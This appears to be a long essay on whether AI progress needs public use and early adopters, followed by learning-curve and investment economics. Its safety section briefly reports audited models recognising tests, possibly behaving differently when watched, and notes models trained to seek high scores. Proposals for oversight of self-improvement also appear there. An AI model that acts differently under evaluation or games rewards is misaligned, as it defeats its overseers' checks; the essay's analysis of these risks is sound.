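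Reed claims that without use, an isolated laboratory would stall in most fields, whatever its scores. This is a stronger claim than that use makes AI improve sooner, but his argument establishes only a need for practice. He describes preparing for weeks to play Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, only to see his plans collapse within minutes. A few more games would presumably have taught him a great deal, whether or not thousands of other people bought the game. He also concedes in a footnote that laboratories could recreate parts of the economy themselves, though he expects this to be slow and expensive, and he thinks they may end up entering industries one at a time. A laboratory that ran its own law firm would get real practice without any early adopters of its model.

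Reed considers the objection that AI researchers might invent a method of learning fast on the job, and replies that they could not tell a good method from a bad one without testing it on varied real problems. This is the weakest step in his argument, because laboratories already have many problems. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's research. A method that learned quickly across all of those might also learn quickly in an office, but nobody has shown whether it would. Reed warns readers that his claims are bombastic, and he relies on examples more than on measurements.

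### Progress before release

Laboratories have recently published figures on models that the public has never used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). The table gives some of the figures as 机器之心 reports them. The capability index combines the results of many tests and is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

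| Date | Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| August 2026 | Unreleased | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| September 2026 | Unreleased | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
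| November 2026 | Unreleased | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The unreleased models improved by more than ten points in three months with no outside users. As with the technologies Funk and Magee studied, a good deal of progress can come before the first sale. However, Anthropic developed these models with money, staff and lessons from earlier models that had customers, so the table does not show how the company would have fared if it had never sold anything.

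Kaplan says that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in what models can do over the past few years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run. He still considers computing power very important, because researchers need it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning.

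OpenAI's record fits less well with the idea that users drive progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines 13 OpenAI models. Their pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. OpenAI was selling its models to the public in both periods, so having users was not enough to produce the faster improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better on this measure than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

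OpenAI's products nevertheless improved a great deal over those years. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell only from 0.904 to 0.902, while the capability index rose from 127 to 149. The gains came from reinforcement learning and from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Researchers disagree about why pretraining sped up. In the forum comment *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The speedup may also be partly an illusion. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. None of these explanations gives the public a direct role.

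### The laboratory as its own customer

Another explanation is that AI now helps to build AI. Anthropic's researchers use the company's models to write code and run experiments, which is real use even though nothing is sold. The factory machines that von Hippel and Tyre studied were a similar case.

Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

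METR credits AI with 80% of the speed-up, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, who thinks the true share is under half. He uses a simple model in which

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, a sensible company will buy more computing power to test the extra ideas. If the company also doubles its computing power, progress doubles, whereas doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%.

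The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the pattern. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, when it adopted reinforcement learning at scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' progress to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. On nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic was late to adopt a known technique, and its own use of AI may have contributed little to its faster progress.

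### Customers' money

Tadepalli's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much revenue contributes to progress. If customers pay for half of a laboratory's research computing, and nobody replaces that money when they leave, progress slows to 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its former pace. If customers also pay half of the researchers, and those researchers leave too, the pace halves. The exponents are uncertain and the halves are hypothetical, but a slowdown of that size would cause a serious delay.

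Money may matter more than this if some ideas work well only in expensive training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. With made-up numbers, it might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design in a small training run and four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A laboratory that could afford only small runs might try such an idea and discard it. Davidson still thinks this would do little to slow research that AI had automated, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time.

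Customers also use computing power that researchers want. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that laboratories slow down by shifting computing power from research to customers. In their example, research on making models more capable falls from 66% to 20% of a company's computing power, while serving customers rises to 51%. The proposal works only if serving customers advances AI much less than research does, at least in the short run. Over several years, the revenue from customers may buy more computing power than they used.

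Investors have also paid for research, though largely because they expect customers later. Most paying customers are not early adopters in the strict sense. Someone who pays for a model because it already writes code more cheaply than the alternative is like the mine owner who used a Newcomen engine.

### Users' data and users' complaints

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best public recipe for building a model and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient in six years.

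That seems to favour Reed, who also thinks data has mattered more than algorithms. But the data came from the public web, not from people using AI. Researchers collected more of it and learned to filter it better, for example by training a program to predict which pages would help. People wrote those pages for their own reasons, so the text was exogenous for AI companies, like the rejected silicon wafers that solar firms bought from chip makers. The supply of text may also run short, as the supply of wafers did. Patel and Han note that nobody is making another internet, and they did not test whether artificial text can replace it.

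Their models were also very small. The largest training run used about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the 10^25 at which Anthropic wants regulation of large developers to begin. The researchers suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text, and that better recipes helped mainly by making huge runs possible.

Little is public about the data companies get from actual users. Dean and Larsen define a category for the computing power spent on customers whose conversations are used in training, either directly or in paraphrase. In their illustrative example, this is 2% of all computing power, compared with 19% for serving other customers. They want companies to publish the real figures. Wider use does not always produce more data, because some customers pay on terms that stop the company from keeping their conversations.

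Wide use has a clearer advantage in finding rare faults. Suppose a model makes a certain serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks. A laboratory that tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. A product that handles a million tasks a day will make the mistake about 100 times a day, and some of those users will complain. Von Hippel and Tyre found that common faults show up without such wide use. A public release is therefore most useful for finding the remaining rare faults in a model that mostly works.

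Once someone finds a fault, what happens next depends on the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for the recent speed-up on several measures and did not find it on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. One possible reason is that laboratories had not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. This fits Reed's view that models improve at what they practise, but it does not support his view that the practice has to come from customers, because laboratories can write such exercises themselves.

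### The price of an answer

Falling prices are AI's closest equivalent to the cost curves in earlier sections. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compiles what it cost between April 2024 and November 2025 to run models on three tests, which cover difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). For the models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

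They estimated the contribution of competition by comparing all models with open-weight ones, which leave sellers little room for profit because any firm can download and run them. They then removed the effect of falling computer hardware prices. The table gives the yearly factors that follow from their estimates.

| Test | Total fall in price | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
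| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The factors in each row multiply to give the total, allowing for rounding. The last column includes the effects of better training data and of training small models on the output of large ones. The estimates are rough: the 90% range for the GPQA-Diamond total is 2.4 to 11.5, and the range for SWE-bench Verified is so wide that prices there may not have fallen at all.

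Gundlach and colleagues tracked prices over time and did not measure how much people had used the models, so Sahal's problem applies fully. If total use had grown tenfold each year, a fivefold yearly fall in price would look like a learning rate of 38%, even if no one had learned anything from use. Customers probably did contribute to the part of the price fall due to competition, since sellers need customers to compete for. There is less reason to think they contributed to the part due to algorithms.

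Meanwhile, the best models became more expensive to run. The cost of setting a new record on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because developers built larger models that reasoned at greater length. To see how much progress this spending had bought, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the yearly improvement in scores twice, once ignoring cost and once holding it fixed. They measured scores in logits, where

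logit(score) = ln(score / (1 - score))

On GPQA-Diamond, the models with the best value improved by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 when cost was held constant. A score of 50% would rise to about 79% after a year at the first rate and about 66% at the second. So roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending per answer. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME (2.60 against 2.20) and SWE-bench Verified (1.10 against 0.89). Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which does not directly make answers more expensive, contributed more to progress on those two benchmarks.

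The GPQA-Diamond finding depends on which models are included. Among the seven that set records, adjusting for cost did not change the trend, but seven models are too few to settle much. Whether the spending can continue is also disputed. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* states the opposing view in its title.

Early adopters may contribute to progress in AI because somebody has to pay the high prices of the most advanced models. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one test of its o3 model. But the price of the highest-scoring group of models on GPQA-Diamond then fell by a factor of about 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest-scoring group. A buyer who waits a year gets the same ability for a small fraction of the price, and it is not clear that prices would have fallen more slowly with fewer early buyers.

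### Where a machine can check the answer

When a computer can check the results, a laboratory can generate as much practice for an AI system as its computing power allows. For example, software can check whether a proof written in a formal language is valid, and a chess program can play itself millions of times, and the result of each game is clear. In such fields, we would expect progress without customers.

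An example from mathematics supports this. gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model that shares its pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. gw dates that model to five or six months after a base model of March 2026, which is before the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mathematicians did not have to buy an inferior version first, although OpenAI's earlier customers may have helped pay for the computers.

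AI research is partly this kind of field too. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could choose better training text by trying different collections and measuring the results. This is a problem for Reed. He expects such research to produce only hollow gains, but a laboratory can measure much of its own success at it.

These measurements can mislead, though, as Kaplan's examples show. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points worse on the capability index. And when a practice environment rewards the wrong thing, heavy reinforcement learning magnifies the error and teaches the model to seek a high score instead of doing the job. Software can be checked only partly by computer. The SWE-bench result matters because a computer can run the tests, but only a maintainer can decide whether the repair is fit to keep.

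Reed's argument is most plausible for work that no automatic test can grade, such as designing a drone for a changing battlefield or judging what voters will accept. Even there, a laboratory can hire experienced people to judge the work, or run a trial with a single hospital, without a public launch. These methods would be slow and would cover only a few situations, so broad deployment should speed progress most in these fields, though neither Reed nor his critics have measured by how much.

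### Gradual release and safety

People also argue that early release makes AI safer, whatever it does for progress. If the public uses each generation of models before the next arrives, developers can find misbehaviour while the systems are still weak enough that mistakes do little harm, and schools, firms and governments have time to adjust. On this view, it is more dangerous to develop AI in secret and then release something far more capable than anything the public has seen.

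Anthropic's own tests give some support to the idea that a laboratory cannot learn everything in private. In automated audits of four recent models, Fable 5.2 behaved best, scoring 2.67 for misalignment compared with 3.19 for the smaller Haiku 5.5, but it also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test. A model that can recognise an audit may behave differently outside one, so ordinary use is a valuable check.

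Gradual release works only if the public uses something close to the strongest model. In August 2026, Anthropic's unreleased model was about 1 point ahead of that month's public release on the capability index. By November, its newest unreleased model was about 7 points ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released. Two comparisons are too few to establish a trend, but people who use Fable 5.2 are learning about a noticeably weaker system than the one Anthropic's staff use.

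Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but the laboratory can still use it to build the next model, which is the use that worries the laboratories most. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Pachocki refers to the "urgency" of establishing shared safety measures and proposes common limits on pretraining loss, which each company would promise not to pass until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

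Kaplan agrees with the aim but objects to using loss as the measure, because it ignores reinforcement learning and a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. A cap might also push laboratories towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would track several measures together and give resident outside evaluators access to unreleased models. He also supports an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait some days before letting a new internal model work on AI research. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

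Reed thinks policymakers pay too much attention to internal use, because he expects the important progress to happen in the economy, where everyone can see it. The unreleased models of 2026 are evidence against this in mathematics and programming, and AI research depends heavily on both. He may still be right about other work. If he is, each release would give people time to adjust to AI, but it would also supply the practice that makes the next model more capable. Those who defend gradual release on safety grounds seldom mention this drawback.

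## What the history implies for investing in a costly frontier

A government or firm that buys a technology while it still costs more than the alternative is paying now for cheaper versions later. If production does lower the cost, Wright's law can be used to estimate how much this will cost. The estimate depends heavily on the learning rate and on how far costs would have fallen anyway, and both are hard to infer from cost records.

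### The cost of reaching parity

Suppose that makers have built 1,000 units of a new machine and the next one costs 100, while an established machine that does the same job costs 50. At a 20% learning rate, the new machine reaches parity, a cost of 50, after about 8,600 units. In general,

experience at parity = current experience × (current cost / established cost)^(1/b)

where b is the exponent in Wright's law. Buyers would pay about 487,000 for the 7,600 extra machines, and the same number of established machines would have cost them about 380,000. Reaching parity therefore costs 107,000. At a 10% learning rate, parity comes only at about 95,600 units, and the excess cost is about 789,000. Halving the learning rate makes the programme seven times as expensive.

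The International Energy Agency's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000) calls this excess "learning investments" and estimates it for solar modules. A learning rate of 20% best fit the records up to 1997, and at that rate modules would need another $60 billion in learning investments before they could compete with fossil fuels. The records were also consistent with a rate of 22%, which would lower the figure to $40 billion, and with 18%, which would raise it to $120 billion.

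If costs keep falling after parity, the buyers eventually get their money back. In the example, at a 20% learning rate and ignoring interest, savings on later machines repay the 107,000 by about the 22,000th unit. At a 10% rate, they repay it by about the 274,000th.

Customers poorly served by the established machine can cover part of the excess cost of the new one. If 3,000 of the early machines go to such customers at 75 each, the excess falls from 107,000 to 32,000. Doctors were such customers for the car, and the IEA recommends looking for these niche markets before relying on subsidies.

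Planners now apply the same arithmetic to much more expensive technologies. *Buying down the Cost of Direct Air Capture* examines what it would take to remove carbon dioxide from the air for $100 a ton, but does not claim to predict that this will happen. Investors in fusion hope its cost will fall from roughly $175 to $80 per megawatt-hour. That would take about 11 times the initial experience at a 20% learning rate and about 170 times at 10%. Woodruff and colleagues note that nobody knows how large the market for fusion plants will be, so there may never be enough orders to reach $80 at the 10% rate.

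### If the cost would fall anyway

Now suppose the new machine also gets 5% cheaper every year whether or not anyone buys it. After 13 to 14 years it costs 50, and a buyer who waited has paid no excess.

The table compares this with buying 1,000 machines a year from the start. The last column shows how much the early buyer saves, relative to the established machine, between reaching parity and year 13.5, when a buyer who waited would reach parity.

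| Learning rate | Years to parity from learning alone | Excess cost | Years to parity with the 5% yearly fall as well | Excess cost | Savings by year 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6 | 107,000 | 3.7 | 66,000 | 172,000 |
| 10% | 95 | 789,000 | 7.3 | 133,000 | 57,000 |
| 0% | Never | – | 13.5 | 299,000 | 0 |

At a 20% learning rate, buying early is clearly better, since the early buyer is 106,000 ahead by the time the other buyer starts. At 10%, the early buyer is 76,000 behind. The early buyer's machines stay cheaper for a while, but the latecomer gains experience quickly, and recovering the loss would take more than twenty further years, even ignoring interest. With no learning, the early buyer gets no benefit from the 299,000 spent.

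The yearly fall in costs also affects how fast to buy. If learning is the only source of progress, the excess cost is the same at any pace, apart from interest. If costs also fall regardless of purchases, buying more slowly is cheaper, because more of the decline comes from outside progress.

A planner who takes the learning rate from a chart may choose the wrong row of the table. By Nordhaus's formula, a chart would show a 20% rate if the true rate were 10%, costs fell 5% a year regardless of output, and total output grew by about 35% a year.

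### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile even when costs do not fall, because the buyer may learn something important in the meantime. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck helped develop this idea into a theory of investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) applies it to spending that a firm cannot recover. A steel plant, for example, is of little use except for making steel, so its resale value collapses just when its owner wants to sell.

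Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now yields a profit of $300. A firm that waits a year can build only if the price has risen, which is worth

0.5 × (1,650 - 800) / 1.1 = $386

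The firm should wait, even though building now looks profitable. It should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642. McDonald and Siegel apply the same logic in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) and find that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

Uncertain prices also weaken the case for producing in order to learn, since experience is worth less if the product may not find a market. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *The Learning Curve and Optimal Production Under Uncertainty*, found that price uncertainty usually reduces the value of building up experience, so a firm needs a higher price before it starts producing.

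But a firm that waits learns only what it can observe from outside. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, considers a project whose difficulty a firm can discover only by starting it. The first phase costs $1. Half the time that finishes the job, and half the time a second phase costing $4 is necessary. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so the project looks unprofitable by a conventional calculation. But a firm that pays for the first phase and abandons the project if a second is necessary can expect to gain 0.5 × 2.80 - 1, or $0.40.

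If the cost depends on outside events, such as the price of steel, investors can learn it by waiting, without spending anything, but if it depends on how hard the work is, they can learn it only by doing the work.

A learning rate is partly the second kind of unknown because, as *A Bayesian Approach to Managing Learning-Curve Uncertainty* recognises, each production run both lowers the cost and shows how fast it is falling. Suppose the machine that costs 100 has no 5% yearly fall, its learning rate is equally likely to be 20% or 10%, and reaching parity is worth 300,000. A buyer who commits to the whole programme faces an expected excess cost of about 448,000, which is more than parity is worth. A buyer who takes 1,000 machines first pays an excess of about 40,000 and then sees whether the cost has fallen to 80 or to 90. Continuing only if it has fallen to 80 gives an expected gain of about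 74,000.

This is the best argument for buying a poor technology early. It justifies a small first order and a willingness to stop, as when the army ordered 13 test aircraft from Boeing. But real costs are noisy, and a single doubling may not distinguish a cost of 80 from one of 90, so the first order has to be large enough to show the difference.

### One bet or several

Spreading investment across rival technologies limits the loss if one fails, as it does in a share portfolio, but it also slows the fall in each one's cost. Suppose that two rival machines each cost 100 after 1,000 units, and that each one's cost falls 20% every time its cumulative production doubles. Buying 7,000 more units of one lowers its cost to about 51, while buying 3,500 more of each lowers both to about 62.

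Way and colleagues combine the two considerations in a model where costs follow Wright's law with random shocks. A buyer who ignores risk should put everything into one technology, and a very cautious buyer should spread purchases. For buyers in between, the best mix can change abruptly. In one of their examples, misestimating a technology's learning rate by less than one percentage point changes the best split from 20:80 to 80:20. Near such a point, both mixes look about equally good in advance, so the expected loss from choosing the wrong one is small, but the choice determines which technology gains most of the experience.

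They also compare an established technology with a newcomer that costs twice as much, has a hundredth of the experience and learns somewhat faster. In this example, buying the newcomer is worthwhile only if total demand is at least 20 times what its makers have already produced. Market size is therefore worth checking before any argument about lock-in. A country buying alone may be right to reject a technology that would be worth supporting if all countries bought it together.

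The interest rate matters as much. In a version with two periods of 30 to 40 years, a buyer who cares little about risk puts everything into the new technology if the interest rate is about 0.3% a year, and nothing if it is about 3%. Many private investors require returns above 3%.

Way and colleagues assume that a single buyer makes all the purchases and gets all the benefit. They also leave out progress that comes without production, though they acknowledge that waiting may be sensible when there is enough such progress.

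### Rivals who learn for free

A private investor usually gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a firm pays the 107,000 to bring the cost of its machine down to 50. To recover the money, it has to sell about 13,500 more machines at 50 while its cost keeps falling. If a rival can copy what the firm has learned, the rival enters at the same cost, competition pushes the price down, and the firm never recovers its investment. Each firm would then prefer that another go first, and private investors may spend too little even when the programme is worthwhile for society.

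How much this matters depends on how easily knowledge spreads. It spread readily among car makers, from France to America and from Ford to Chevrolet. In solar power, the IEA suggests that electricity from European panels became cheaper unusually fast in the 1980s partly because Europe started late and could draw on American and Japanese experience.

The IEA argues for government support of expensive technologies where prices do not reflect all the costs and benefits to outsiders, chiefly because polluters do not pay for the damage from climate change. Otherwise, it would expect markets to choose well by themselves.

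Fear of rivals can also push firms to invest sooner. Pindyck notes that a firm cannot always wait, for example when a competitor is about to enter a market that has room for only one. Firms in a race may all spend at once and together spend too much.

### Who gained from the car

The American car industry looks more like a race than like a frontier that private investors neglected. Raff and Trajtenberg report that hundreds of firms entered every year and that the total came to well over a thousand. Their own data include only firms big enough to be worth listing at the New York show:

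| Year | Car makers in the data |
|---|---|
| 1910 | 224 |
| 1920 | 126 |
| 1930 | 45 |
| 1940 | 21 |

The data include 224 makers in 1910 and 21 in 1940. At most 9% of the 1910 makers were therefore still in the data in 1940, and the true share is lower because some of the 21 entered later. Suppose an investor picked one of the 224 at random and lost everything if it disappeared. To break even on average, the investor would have needed a surviving firm to return at least 11 times the original stake. Matching 5% interest over the thirty years would have required about 46 times the stake. This calculation exaggerates the losses, since some firms paid dividends before they closed and others sold out to larger companies. Ford's owners certainly did well, but Raff and Trajtenberg did not collect data on investors' returns, so how the average investor did remains unclear.

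The buyers' gains are much clearer. Between 1906 and 1940 the price of a car of given quality fell by about 85% after inflation. Buyers in 1940 had paid none of the early development costs, and competition among the surviving makers kept prices low. Buyers in 1906 paid the most for the worst cars, though most of them got a product they wanted.

A technology can therefore benefit society greatly and still be a poor investment for the typical person who financed it. People who cite the car as a reason to invest in a new technology often treat the whole country's gains as a guide to what an investor will earn.

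### Successes that people remember

The car is also a biased example, because people remember it for having succeeded. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a hundred clumsy new technologies reach the market, ninety find early adopters, and ten of those ninety eventually become cheap and good. Anyone who studies only the ten successes will find that all of them had early adopters, but a new technology with early adopters would still have only about a one-in-nine chance of succeeding.

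Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together, had many admirers and paying passengers, and it flew commercially from 1976 to 2003. Its makers built 20 aircraft, including prototypes, but only 14 went into airline service, and no successor followed.

The blog essay *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) uses supersonic flight as a warning about AI. Raffel recounts a talk in which Maciej Cegłowski said that Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its supersonic project in the 1960s, when many people expected aircraft to keep getting faster. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747, because halving Atlantic crossing times was not worth the extra cost and noise.

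Twenty supersonic aircraft may have been too few for learning by doing to lower costs very far. At a 20% learning rate, the twentieth would still have cost about 38% as much to build as the first. But building more would not have solved the high fuel use of supersonic flight or the sonic boom, which led governments to restrict flights over land. Concorde gives a reason, which the car's history does not, to ask whether more production could overcome the obstacle.

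Raffel suspects that language models are already capable enough for many users. He cites estimates that the cost of training the best models grows about fivefold each year, and thinks it may be wiser to shrink models that are already good enough. One weakness in the comparison with aircraft is that supersonic flight never became cheap, while by Raffel's own figures the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. Gains at the frontier have also continued, as the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem showed a few months after he wrote. His point about demand is stronger. Someone who wants a recipe doesn't need a model that can solve such problems, so the most expensive models need enough customers with difficult work.

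### What AI companies are committing

Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026, ahead of its public share sale, gives unusually detailed figures for a company at this frontier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report, gives revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, and the operating loss was $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, the company made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the previous quarter.

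Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes a much larger net loss of $23.3 billion mainly to computing costs. Nolan attributes most of it to an accounting charge on notes that holders can convert into shares. Nolan's explanation is more plausible because the operating loss was small.

Current customers therefore roughly cover current costs, unlike buyers of the machine that costs 100 when its rival costs 50. The gamble is in future spending. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or 13 years of revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Rubio-Licht reports that about $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is about $26 billion a quarter, 1.5 times the company's current quarterly revenue.

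Revenue grew 47% in the latest quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before. If it kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would pass $26 billion within two quarters, but at 10% it would take five. Even then, the company would also have to pay its staff and other costs, although some of the new capacity will replace computing power it now rents.

Under Pindyck's theory, these commitments are risky because the spending is hard to reverse, while customers pay mostly for what they use and many can leave when they like. Anthropic could keep the option to stop by renting computing power for short periods, but according to the filing, this "currently costs significantly more". By signing long contracts, the company saves that money but gives up the option.

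A laboratory that delays investing may lose customers and researchers to rivals, and may find that suppliers have already sold their capacity. But competition also limits what a leader can earn. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### Leading or following

For most users of AI, waiting is the obvious choice because the price of a given ability falls so fast. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, reports that matching GPT-3's performance cost $60 per million tokens (pieces of text) in late 2021 and six cents three years later. At that pace, the price halves in under four months, compared with 13 to 14 years in the machine example. By mid-2026, the best models anyone could download were months behind the best private ones.

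Watkins warns that cheaper AI does not mean smaller bills, because the newest models use far more text per task. If the price per unit of text falls by 90% but a task takes 50 times as many units, the bill rises fivefold. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months.

He advises firms to sort projects by how soon competitors will get the same capability almost for free. A hospital should buy software that drafts doctors' notes on short contracts, because every other hospital will soon have it. It might pay for the newest models on a few harder problems, such as matching patients to clinical trials, and drop any projects that miss targets set in advance. This follows Pindyck's two-phase project, because the hospital can learn whether a model works there only by trying it.

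Watkins's advice would depend on how far the best models lead the free ones. If free models stay within a year of the best, a firm should spend as little as it can at the frontier. If the gap is 18 months or more and makes a difference in real work, access to the best models becomes worth paying for. The evidence from mid-2026 fits the first case better, but it covers only released models.

How much an AI laboratory gains from leading depends on how much of its knowledge stays private. Leadership in AI might last longer than it did in the car industry if the best models speed up the research that produces the next ones, because a laboratory can use a model without showing it to anyone. If that effect is weak, a laboratory a year behind gets most of the knowledge at a fraction of the cost, though it misses the high prices that customers pay for new abilities at first.

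However, not everyone can follow, because next year's cheap models depend on somebody paying for expensive ones now. This is the usual argument for governments to support a frontier. It is weak for commercial AI while a single company is committing $895 billion, but stronger for uses that investors neglect because the benefits go to people who cannot pay.

Harm to outsiders is a reason for private investors to spend less than they otherwise would. If a more capable model could do permanent damage, releasing it is an irreversible investment in Pindyck's sense, and time spent testing it first has a value that does not appear in the laboratory's accounts. Small, reversible trials can provide much of the information that can be learned only through use.
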